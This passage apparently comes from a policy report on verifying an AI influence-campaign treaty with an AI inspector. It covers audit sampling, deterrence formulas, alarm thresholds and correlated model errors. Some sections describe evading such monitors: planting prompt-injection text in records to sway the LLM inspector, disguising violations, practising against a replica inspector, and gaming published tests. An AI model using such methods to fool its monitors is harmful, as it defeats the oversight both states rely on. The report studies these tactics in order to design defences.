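The size of the facility has only a tiny effect on the chance of finding a violation, and that effect exists because auditors would not pick the same record twice. If a small facility has 100,000 records and 100 of them are violations, a sample of 3,000 has a 95.3% chance of including at least one. For a facility with 17 billion records and the same violation rate, the chance is 95.0%.

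These figures hold only if the judge makes no errors and the inspecting state chooses the records after it receives the hashes, in a way its rival can't predict. The formula also covers only records in the committed set. If a state routes all its banned requests around the tap, *p* is zero within that set, and no sample of any size will find a violation.

### Seals, cameras and AI at nuclear sites

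Inspectors rely on seals and cameras to tell whether somebody opened a server cabinet at night or moved a container of nuclear fuel, because a network tap can't show this. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

A seal has a unique identity and shows damage if anyone opens it, so an inspector can tell whether a container has stayed shut since the last visit. An authenticated camera signs each image with a secret key inside a case that reveals tampering. If someone later edits an image, the signature no longer matches, and missing images leave a gap in the sequence. But the camera would also sign an image of a photograph held in front of its lens, so inspectors compare the footage with the seals, their own measurements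 and what the facility declared. Cankaya would use seals and cameras to protect the taps and the sealed room, but doubts that they can keep out a highly capable state without guards or other physical monitoring.

Cameras produce far more footage than people can comfortably watch. At some facilities, inspectors need several working days to review one month of video, according to Thomas, Passerini and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. They trained a neural network to find the casks that hold spent nuclear fuel, using images from 23 cameras at five facilities. On 475 test images it achieved a mean average precision of 92.9%, a measure that reflects both how many of the casks the network finds and how many of its detections are correct, so it is not the percentage of casks found. The test images came from the same collection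 as the training images, so the network might do worse at a new facility.

*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that looks for casks moving from cooling ponds to dry storage. It marks these events in the IAEA's review software for inspectors to interpret. In tests it was far more accurate than the motion detector inspectors normally use.

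The European Union's nuclear inspectors, at Euratom, are introducing another tool. In one six-month period it cut the number of events for manual review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, which developed the tool, says it still catches everything that matters. The 98% cut measures the work saved, but not how often the tool would miss a real diversion. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* that inspectors train a separate model for each camera and area because facilities differ so much. Rival states would therefore have to agree on each of these models.

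The IAEA also uses AI to sort public information. Twice a day, its software collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts and predicts how relevant each item is. An analyst then confirms or discards each item. The agency compares this material with what states declare and what its inspectors find.

In all these cases, AI helps people decide what to look at. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, concludes that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. An answer-only inspector would have much more authority than any of these tools, so the tools' success is only modest evidence that states would accept one.

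### Sites that nobody declared

Honest records from one building don't show what happens in another. Before the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated its inspections on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to find secret ones, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

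Governments then strengthened the system. The IAEA now uses satellite images and tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspicious places. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, it can visit these places much more easily. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system. But there were at most a few known attempts to cheat, and the record would not include any secret facility that nobody has found.

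For AI, Baker's 2025 report proposes six layers of verification, so that a state that gets past one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
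| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check whether the declared work adds up | The analysis is unfinished and needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

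Baker thinks each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. The three technical layers need much more development, but governments could start using the other three fairly soon. Those three are also the most useful for finding a hidden site, since a tap or power meter works only where somebody has installed it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for other clues, including waste heat, unusual electricity use, and suspicious imports or payments. They note that a state could try to avoid detection by building underground and pumping the heat into a lake, putting the data centre inside a power station, or buying chips through shell companies. Hiding from all these methods at once would be harder, especially for a project that needs many chips and employees.

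Baker's layers are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, such as training a powerful model, but an influence campaign can be far smaller. Each chip in Cankaya's reference fleet handles about 85,000 requests a day, so a campaign that makes 10,000 could run on a single server in an ordinary office, where satellites would not detect it. The two states can enforce their ban inside the declared data centres. But a "pass" should name the sites it covers, and neither state should take it as proof that its rival is running no campaigns elsewhere.

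## Keeping detection reliable when the inspected party adapts

The inspected state can hand over genuine and complete records and still escape detection if it learns what the inspector recognises and changes its behaviour accordingly. A certification test can't measure this in advance, because the people who wrote the test cases had no real violation to hide from this model, while anyone who breaks the rule after certification knows that the model may read the evidence.

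Suppose an inspector recognises 93 of every 100 violations in its test. Once inspections begin, the people responsible for those 93 have a reason to stop or disguise them, while the people responsible for the other seven can carry on. If all 93 violations stop, the inspector will catch none of the seven that remain, but the number of violations will have fallen by 93%. If all 93 are successfully disguised, the inspector will also catch none, but the number of violations won't have fallen. The inspecting state can't tell these outcomes apart, because it receives a "pass" every week in both.

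### Honest adjustment, compliance in letter only, and concealment

| Adaptation | In a data centre | In a car factory | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adjustment | The operator closes accounts that run influence campaigns | Engineers fit better pollution controls | None |
| Compliance in letter only | A customer spreads a campaign over many accounts, with 19 posts in each | Engineers tune the engine for the speeds used in the official test | Rewrite the test |
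| Concealment | A customer disguises a campaign as something harmless | Engineers install software that recognises the test | Better detection, and penalties |

A state that follows the letter of a rule but not its purpose has not broken the rule, so any punishment would be for the drafters' mistake. The treaty should, however, make any attempt to mislead the inspector a violation in itself, whether or not it works. An honest operator that fears false alarms might also overcorrect and turn away novelists and exiles whose work the rule allows.

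### Gaming a published test

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes adaptation as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and Contestant may alter a case after seeing the rule but before Jury judges it. Jury wants its answers to match the truth about the original cases. Contestant gets +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection. Any changes reduce this payoff by an amount both players know, so Contestant alters a case that would otherwise be rejected whenever the changes needed for acceptance would reduce the payoff by less than 2.

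Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. Suppose the school wants children whose homes have at least 101 books, and each book costs 0.05. If it publishes that limit, a family with 62 books will buy another 39 for 1.95, and the limit will no longer separate families who already had 101 books from those who didn't. The school can correct this by requiring 140 books. A family with 101 will then buy 39 more, while a family with 100 would need 40, which costs 2 and isn't worth it. The school's decisions are right again, but deserving families with 101 to 139 books have had to buy more just to qualify.

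Two states could likewise make the inspector's test stricter than the rule. If the rule bans campaigns of 20 messages, the inspector might look more closely at any customer with 10. This works only if evasion takes significant effort or money. If opening another account takes neither, no limit is low enough, and the inspector should count messages across linked accounts instead.

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily change a message's length but would lose money by removing a harmful link, since the link was the point of the message. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only a little and the cost estimates were partly wrong. However, the spammers' reactions were simulated, and real spammers may be more inventive. The two states should likewise base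 the test on things a campaign can't do without, such as a foreign audience and a hidden source, rather than on wording, which is easy to change.

There is no general method for designing a test that withstands gaming. Hardt and colleagues proved that when there are no limits on how hard or easy each change is for the inspected party, even getting close to the best possible rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient method can always find even a rule that no small change would improve, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong.

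### Volkswagen's emissions software

In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its employees had hidden diesel cars' emissions from an automatic test. According to the agreement, supervisors realised in 2006 that their engineers could not design a diesel engine that both met strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough buyers. They knew that regulators would test the cars on rollers, following published speed patterns, so engineers wrote software that recognised those patterns. When some engineers objected, a supervisor told them, in substance, not to get caught. The cars met the limit during tests but sometimes emitted 35 times the limit on the road.

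The software later became better at recognising tests. Parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made road mode the default and added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in older cars during maintenance, and employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

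Road testing, a different kind of measurement, exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three cars, and two of them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Regulators followed up with more tests and increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees spent over a year offering false explanations. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected vehicles, a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. In Associated Press' *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015), EPA official Christopher Grundler disputed the idea that regulators would never have found out by themselves, pointing out that European regulators had been looking into road emissions since 2012.

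Three cars were enough to reveal the problem because the software was in every car of the type. A single influence campaign among 17 billion daily requests is much harder to find. But the data centre's design prevents Volkswagen's trick of behaving well only during tests. The inspecting state picks its sample after it has received the hashes, so the inspected state can't know in advance which requests will be checked and would have to disguise its violations all the time.

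### Text aimed at the inspector

Unlike an exhaust meter, a language model receives its instructions and the evidence in the same form, as text, so words planted in a record can influence how the model judges that record. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the inspection less accurate, because the inspector has to read the raw files.

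Agentic Witnessing also limits the damage that planted text can do. Because the company has already committed to its files, it can't adjust planted text in response to the questions. The inspecting party can ask questions designed to uncover such text. If the company's program hides a file from a search and later supplies it, the inspector can notice the discrepancy and stop. Any planted text that the inspector reads stays in the signed transcript.

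Rowstron accepts that a company may still get a false "pass", and relies on the fear of later exposure to deter cheating. Rowstron also thinks a cheat would probably be caught during the inspection, but the experiments measured correctness and speed and didn't test whether planted text could mislead the inspector.

Assigning blame would be harder in the two states' data centres. A company is responsible for its own code, but customers write the requests that a data centre answers, and any of them could plant text without the state's knowledge. A signed transcript proves that the text was there but doesn't show who wanted it there. The inspector should pass such a record on for closer examination, and the treaty should not count it as a breach by the state without further evidence.

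### When cheating stops being worthwhile

No inspector will detect every disguised violation, so the states also need to make cheating not worth the risk. Game theorists have worked on this since the 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied how best to use a limited number of inspections, for example to check suspicious tremors under a nuclear test ban. This grew into the theory of *inspection games*. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present it as an extension of statistical testing to cases where the inspected party can choose its behaviour, and may manipulate the data, with the test in mind.

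The basic condition for deterrence needs four quantities:

- *g* is what a violation is worth to the state if nobody detects it.
- *L* is the state's net loss if it is caught.
- *q* is the probability that an audit covers the violation.
- *d* is the probability that the inspector then recognises it.

The state is caught with probability *qd*, so the expected value of cheating is

(1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdL* = *g* − *qd*(*g* + *L*)

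If honesty is worth zero, cheating doesn't pay when this value is negative, which means

*qd* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state under an arms-control treaty. Suppose the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if caught. To deter a violation, the chance of catching it must exceed 1/10. If the inspector recognises 93% of the violations it inspects, the probability of inspection, *q*, must exceed 0.1/0.93, or about 10.8%. If the state adapts so that the inspector recognises only 50%, *q* must exceed 20%.

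| Share of violations the inspector recognises | Audit probability that must be exceeded | The same, if the state can explain away half of all detections |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10.8% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | No audit rate is enough |
| 10% | No audit rate is enough | No audit rate is enough |

The last column reflects Cankaya's concern that a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and that a state has less to fear if it can plausibly blame a malfunction. Avenhaus shows that false alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from honesty if it can be punished even when honest.

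A larger penalty can make up for worse detection. Raising *L* from 9 to 19 halves the required chance of being caught, to 5%. But few treaty penalties can be forced on a powerful state, and some violations may be worth more to it than avoiding any of them. If *g* is 9 and *L* is 1, the state is deterred only if it expects to be caught more than 90% of the time.

Deterrence is more reliable with large samples. If a state makes 10,000 banned requests a day, weekly samples of 3,000 give a 9% yearly chance of detection, just short of the 10% needed for deterrence. With samples of 5 million, *q* is 95% in a single week, so deterrence would hold until *d* fell to about 10.5%.

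A larger sample doesn't help if the inspector makes the same mistake every time. When a model misses violations at random, each additional violation gives it another chance to catch one, but a good disguise may fool it on every record in a campaign. The relevant value of *d* is therefore the probability that the whole disguise fails, which is hard to estimate from certification results for separate records.

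### The covert adversary

In cryptography, a *covert adversary* is an opponent who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, think this describes many companies, politicians and diplomats. Their definition of security allows some cheating to succeed, but guarantees that the honest parties detect any attempt with probability at least *ε*, the *deterrence factor*.

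In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. This gives a deterrence factor of 1/2, and using ten copies raises it to 9/10. By the condition above, a factor of 1/2 deters a party who would lose more from being caught than they could gain by cheating. With a factor of 9/10, the loss need only exceed one-ninth of the gain.

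Cankaya builds the data-centre design around this kind of opponent. Unlike an openly hostile state, which can attack as often as it likes, a covert one has to stay hidden every time, so several imperfect checks can be enough to deter it. Cankaya also notes that a state could build a replica of the inspection system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably. A value of *d* measured against unpractised attackers would then be far too high.

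Volkswagen behaved much like a covert adversary. In April 2014, employees gave a supervisor a presentation listing the possible fines per vehicle, but the concealment continued for more than a year. The threat of criminal and civil penalties, which eventually came to about $7,300 per car, did not deter the people responsible. They presumably thought that regulators were unlikely to find the software, or that it was too late to confess. A treaty could encourage confession by setting a lower penalty for violations that a state reports itself.

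### Unpredictable timing

Random inspections work only if the inspected party can't anticipate them. Avenhaus describes ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where fines brought in about half of what the inspectors cost. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before any checks began.

A host can also count past visits to work out when it is safe to cheat. Suppose inspectors may visit a site in four months of a calendar year. If they choose the months at random and all four fall before September, the host can safely cheat for the rest of the year. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) calculates a better probability of visiting in each month from the number of months and visits left. If the host would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation, the inspectors should visit in the first month with probability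 232/794, or 29%. In the second month, the probability should be 24% if they visited in the first and 31% if they didn't.

The inspectors can announce these odds without giving away the dates. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who credibly commits to the random schedule does better than one who doesn't, because the host then obeys the rule while any visits remain. Random timing therefore conflicts very little with the inspected state's right to know the test. Its main drawbacks are that inspectors must be kept on call and given access at short notice.

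Visits to check seals and cables still need to be unpredictable. This matters less for audits of requests, because the inspecting state can use the hashes to sample any earlier week. A state that waits until after the year's last audit to break the rules gains nothing if the next audit can cover December.

### Undisclosed and rotating models

The EPA responded to the Volkswagen scandal by adding secret tests. In a letter, the EPA (2015) told carmakers to expect additional tests under any conditions that might reasonably occur in normal driving. Grundler refused to describe the tests and said of the carmakers, "They don't need to know," according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*. The agency warned that certification would take longer.

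This was fair to honest carmakers because they still knew the emissions limit and the range of conditions in which they had to meet it. Similarly, the two states could each know the rule, the violation test and the agreed cases, but not which records the inspector will read.

Hiding the model is harder to justify. An open model lets a cheat practise evading it, but it also lets an honest state check its own records before an audit. Hardt and colleagues also warn that secrecy is hard to maintain, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results.

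Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people must guess the rule. They define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people respond to their guess, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. In experiments with loan requests, this difference could be quite large, and secrecy especially harmed applicants with few social connections to learn from. The difference could also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduced errors. The lender designed its rule for people who knew it, so the results are a reason not to keep such a rule secret, but they don't prove that openness is always better.

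*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a compromise in which the designer reveals a set of possible rules that includes the real one. The states could publish a list of five certified models and draw one at random for each week's audit. Suppose a disguise works against three of the five, and every week's sample includes part of the campaign. A permanent inspector chosen from those three would never catch the campaign. With a weekly draw, the chance of catching it within four weeks is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

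Rotation fails against a disguise that fools all five models, and a state can practise against every model on a published list. Rotation also requires the states to certify five models instead of one. An honest state may complain that the same record would pass one week and fail the next. To address this, the states could have the other four models read any record that causes an alarm before announcing a violation.

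### Reading old records with newer software

If a state fools this year's inspector, a better one may still detect the violation five years later. Cankaya's design allows old records to be screened again because they must still match their hashes, and engineers can change the screening software without replacing any equipment.

This can restore deterrence after a successful adaptation. Suppose an audit covers a violation with probability 15% and the inspector recognises it half the time. The chance of being caught is 7.5%, which is below the required 10%. If a later audit has another 15% chance of covering the violation and its newer inspector recognises 90% of violations, the total rises to

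0.075 + 0.925 × 0.15 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20

A late discovery hurts the state less, because the leaders responsible may have left office and an election can't be rerun. But even if the state keeps its gain of 1 and the later penalty counts for only 4.5, the expected value of cheating is still negative: 0.80 − 0.125 × 3.5 − 0.075 × 9, or about −0.31.

Keeping every record would require a lot of storage. If each request and answer takes up 8 kilobytes, the data centre produces about 50 petabytes of records a year. The states could instead keep a random 1%, chosen after the hashes are fixed. This sample would take up half a petabyte a year and still include about 100 requests a day from a campaign that makes 10,000 a day. Old records are also a target for thieves, and customers may object to long storage, so the treaty should set a date for deleting them.

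Rechecking past conduct with a newer inspector conflicts with the right to know the test more than random timing does, because a state can't check today's conduct against a model that doesn't exist yet. The newer inspector should therefore apply the rule and the agreed cases as they stood when the state acted. If it finds a violation where an earlier inspector passed the state, the states should investigate whether someone hid a violation or the new model applies the same wording more strictly.

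### Transcripts that don't teach evasion

Signed transcripts are easy to make and help with this investigation because they show what the earlier inspector read. In Rowstron's system, however, the inspected party can also read the inspector's reasoning. This can help an honest state understand the test, but it can also show a dishonest one which disguises work. One compromise is to encrypt the reasoning so that the two states can open it only together, during a dispute.

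A transcript is more useful if it can convince outsiders. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's protocol to give an honest party a certificate when it detects cheating. The certificate can persuade a third party without revealing the honest party's secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. This works for breaches of a cryptographic protocol, so it would help prove that a state had altered a committed record. Deciding whether a text belongs to an influence campaign would still require judgement.

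### Human spot checks

States can measure how far detection has slipped by testing the inspector on new disguised violations. Each state could have a team write these, mix them with ordinary records in the sealed room, and count how many the inspector recognises. This would work better than testing it on random records, which would rarely include a request from a small campaign. If the inspector recognises 150 out of 300, the states can be 95% confident that it would catch between about 44% and 56% of similar violations. They can then put the new value of *d* into the deterrence condition and raise the audit rate if necessary. The estimate may still be too high if the other side's best disguises are better than the team's.

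A joint team could also read real records that a second model flags as suspicious, much as road tests gave regulators a different view of Volkswagen's cars. Like any human inspection, this would reveal more confidential information. Cankaya would avoid manual inspection where possible, to protect confidentiality and because the system may have to screen millions of requests a day.

Spot checks can conflict with the right to know the test in two ways. Human readers may apply standards that nobody wrote down, so they should do no more than refer a record to the joint committee, which must judge it by the signed test. The inspected state may also ask to see the disguised violations that the inspector missed, to check that they were violations. Copies would show it which disguises work, so its experts should examine the violations in the sealed room and take no copies away.

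## Setting the alarm threshold

An inspector that rarely makes mistakes can still flag more compliant records than violations, because compliant records are far more common. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. To control it, the two states must decide how sure the inspector has to be before it flags a record, and how many flags in one audit should set off an alarm.

### Three false flags or 0.03

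In a weekly audit of 3,000 workloads, an inspector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag three records on average, even if the state is honest. That is 156 a year. Suppose a cheating state breaks the rule in 0.1% of its workloads, and the inspector's *sensitivity*, the share of violations it recognises, is 90%. The average number of flags is then

3 × 0.9 + 2,997 × 0.001 ≈ 5.7

One audit can barely tell the two states apart, because the number of flags varies by chance. If the average is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* flags roughly follows the Poisson distribution:

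*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

If seven flags set off the alarm, an honest state would trigger it in about 3% of audits, or once or twice a year. The cheating state would trigger it in only 35%.

With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the states can treat a single flag as an alarm. An honest state triggers the alarm as rarely as before, but a cheating state now has little chance of escaping detection.

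| | False-positive rate of 0.1%, alarm at seven flags | False-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, alarm at one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Average flags per audit, honest state | 3 | 0.03 |
| Average flags per audit, cheating state | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance of an alarm, honest state | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of an alarm, cheating state | 35% | 93% |

Even with the better inspector, one alarm doesn't prove that a state is cheating. Suppose the inspecting state initially put the chance of cheating on this scale at 1%. An alarm is about 32 times as likely from a cheating state as from an honest one, so it raises that chance to about 24%. If a fresh sample sets off another alarm the next week, the chance rises to 91%.

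Small campaigns are much harder, because even this inspector would raise about 50 false flags in the sample of 5 million records needed to catch one. Getting back to 0.03 false flags would require a false-flag rate of 6 in a billion. To demonstrate that rate, the model would have to judge 500 million compliant records without a mistake.

### How often models get it wrong

*CXBench* (2026) tested a task similar to the inspector's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read logs of an AI customer-service agent and judged whether the agent had followed the required procedures. It failed 83 of the 93 logs that human experts had failed, a sensitivity of 89%. It also failed 4 of the 27 logs that the experts had passed, a false-positive rate of 15%. At that rate, 3,000 compliant workloads would produce about 440 false flags.

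With only 27 compliant logs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 34%. The gap between 15% and 0.1% is still large, even though the comparison is harsh because the agent could have broken a rule in any of these logs, while most requests in a data centre look nothing like a violation.

Models can also be too lenient, as some were in the EU AI Act test by Marino and colleagues, even though the prompts were meant to discourage leniency.

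Ordinary classifiers can reach much lower false-positive rates on narrower tasks. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes software that looks for malicious packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it produced 2.48 real alerts and 2.18 false ones a day, almost the same ratio as in the cheating state's weekly audit. That ratio is fine for PyPI's maintainers, who can check the alerts in a few minutes, but it would be much worse for two governments if every alert led to a diplomatic protest.

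The same software shows that a false-positive rate measured in one place may not hold in another. One setting wrongly flagged 10% of harmless packages in one dataset, but only about 3% of the harmless packages that a company used. The states should therefore measure the rate in each data centre during a trial period in which alarms have no consequences. A joint committee would need to examine the flagged records, because a state that cheated during the trial could otherwise make its violations look like false alarms.

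### Why a second reading helps less than expected

The states could have a second model read every flagged record and count only those that both models flag. If each model has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only one record in a million. An honest state would then get a false flag about once every six years. The combined sensitivity would fall to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), but the chance of catching the cheating state in one audit would still be 91%.

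But like panels of models, the two readers will probably share some mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

If two models each have a false-positive rate *f* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both wrongly flag a compliant record is

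*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.001 and *ρ* = 0.56, this is 0.056%, so an honest state would still expect 1.7 false flags an audit, and the second reading would remove less than half of the false flags. If the factor of 7.7 carried over instead of the correlation, the honest state would expect only 0.02. The correlation and the factor come from the same experiment, where each model erred 7–9% of the time, but they lead to very different predictions when errors are rarer. The states can't tell from published results which one would hold, so they need to run both models on a large set of compliant records and count how many both flag.

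Adding more models has limited value. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/*ρ*, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so these results are most relevant to borderline records.

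A different kind of reader might add more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were right 66% of the time. Giving the second reader different evidence, such as payment records or the history of the customer's account, may work better. A person could also do the second reading, but this would give up some secrecy.

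### Waiting, answering "unsure" and asking for more proof

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the states can tell honesty from cheating if they count flags over ten weeks. In that time, the honest state averages 30 flags and the cheating state 57. An alarm at 45 flags would catch the cheating state more than 95% of the time and accuse the honest state in 0.6% of ten-week periods. The inspector doesn't need a memory for this, because it can read all ten samples in one run.

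The delay is a serious drawback if the campaign concerns an election next month. The method also depends on knowing the false-positive rate precisely. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, perhaps because customers started writing more political novels, an honest state would reach 45 flags about half the time. And a model that wrongly flags one novelist will probably do so every week, so the audit should count flagged customers instead of flagged records.

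Letting the inspector answer "unsure" keeps some doubtful records from becoming accusations. Kohli mentions a 2025 method called Trust-or-Escalate, in which a model refers a case to a person when its confidence is too low. In a data centre, the first referral could go to a second model in the sealed room that reads the customer's other requests. A person or model has to examine these cases, because a well-disguised violation will often look doubtful too. Skipping the check when models agree is unsafe, because all nine of Kohli's models gave the same wrong verdict on many questions.

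The states should also demand stronger evidence for graver steps. If *F* is the harm done by acting against an honest state and *M* is the harm done by ignoring a real violation, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

Reading more records inside the sealed room does almost no harm, so one doubtful flag is enough to justify it. If a false public accusation would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the accuser should be at least 90% sure before making one. In the earlier example, the probability of a violation is only 24% after one alarm, but it reaches 91% after alarms in two successive weeks, just enough to justify an accusation.

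### Whether to tolerate more false alarms

The developers of the Auditor in a box prototype would make the inspector more sensitive and accept more false alarms, because missed violations are not reviewed again. They reason that a wrongly flagged party can clear itself on appeal, since evidence of its innocence must exist somewhere, while a guilty party has no such evidence.

Critics of Cankaya's data-centre design worry that if the inspector often flags harmless work, the inspecting state may learn to ignore the flags, and a cheat can pass off real violations as more false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a state could make 1.7 million banned requests a day and raise the average number of weekly flags only from 3 to 3.27. Cankaya also argues that the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting state treats every error as deliberate cheating, and points to the overconfident intelligence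 about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

The developers' argument works if someone investigates every flag. Honest states would then clear nearly all of their flags, so the cheat's would stand out. But 156 investigations a year would take a lot of work and might expose many private records, so the two governments would be tempted to rush them. The first reading in the sealed room should probably be very sensitive, and the final verdict strict. False flags that the second reading clears never leave the room, so they use only computing time and give a cheat no excuse.

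### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the doubtful sites, but the Soviets feared that the inspectors would spy.

Estimates of the number of doubtful events varied enormously. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that a US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the real number was about zero.

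As the estimates fell, the Americans asked for fewer inspections. They wanted about 20 a year in 1960. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, asked for eight to ten, and the Americans later lowered the request to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three, saying that even these were unnecessary and that he was granting them only to reach an agreement. Daley argues that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it would accept, not on seismology.

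American officials disagreed about what a few inspections could achieve. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to prevent a significant test. If inspectors chose among 60 events at random, three inspections would have a 5% chance of including a single hidden test, and seven would have a 12% chance. If there were five hidden tests, the chance of including at least one would be 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven.

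For an inspection to succeed, the right event had to be chosen, the instruments had to detect the explosion, the search area had to contain the site, and the team had to find evidence there. Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, combined these four probabilities and put the chance of discovering a violation at 1 in 100 with five inspections, or 3 in 100 with six under more generous assumptions.

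A small annual quota also created a timing problem. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator William Foster pointed out that inspectors would have to save one of three inspections until nearly the end of the year, leaving only two for the other months. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota covering several years, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) shows. A press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

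A better second measurement came too late to help. Seismologists had relied on the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior. In 1963, researchers reported that most earthquakes also produced surface waves 5 to 10 times as strong as those from explosions of similar size. The second measurement worked because it covered a different kind of wave. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, comparing the two kinds of wave had made monitoring as good as the Americans had wanted in 1963.

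Governments can still fail to use the evidence they have. In August 1997, the United States accused Russia of a probable nuclear test after satellites saw suspicious activity at an Arctic test site and a station in Finland recorded a tremor. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that the tremor was an earthquake more than 130 kilometres from the test site, but at the same distance from the Finnish station. Data from another Finnish station would have ruled out the test site, but the American analysts had not used them.

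Two states with AI data centres could have the same argument over how many flagged records they may investigate outside the sealed room. With 156 false flags a year, a quota of three or seven would leave almost all of them unexplained. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an honest state would average 1.6 false flags a year, and a quota of three would cover all of them in 93% of years.

A fixed quota has a weakness that it didn't have in 1963. The Soviet Union couldn't create earthquakes to use up the quota, but a state could fill its data centre with harmless requests that look like propaganda and use up its rival's investigations. One possible remedy is to make the quota a percentage of unidentified events, as the American proposal of 1960 did at 30%. Each decoy would then also increase the number of investigations allowed.

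## Contesting a verdict when the evidence stays secret

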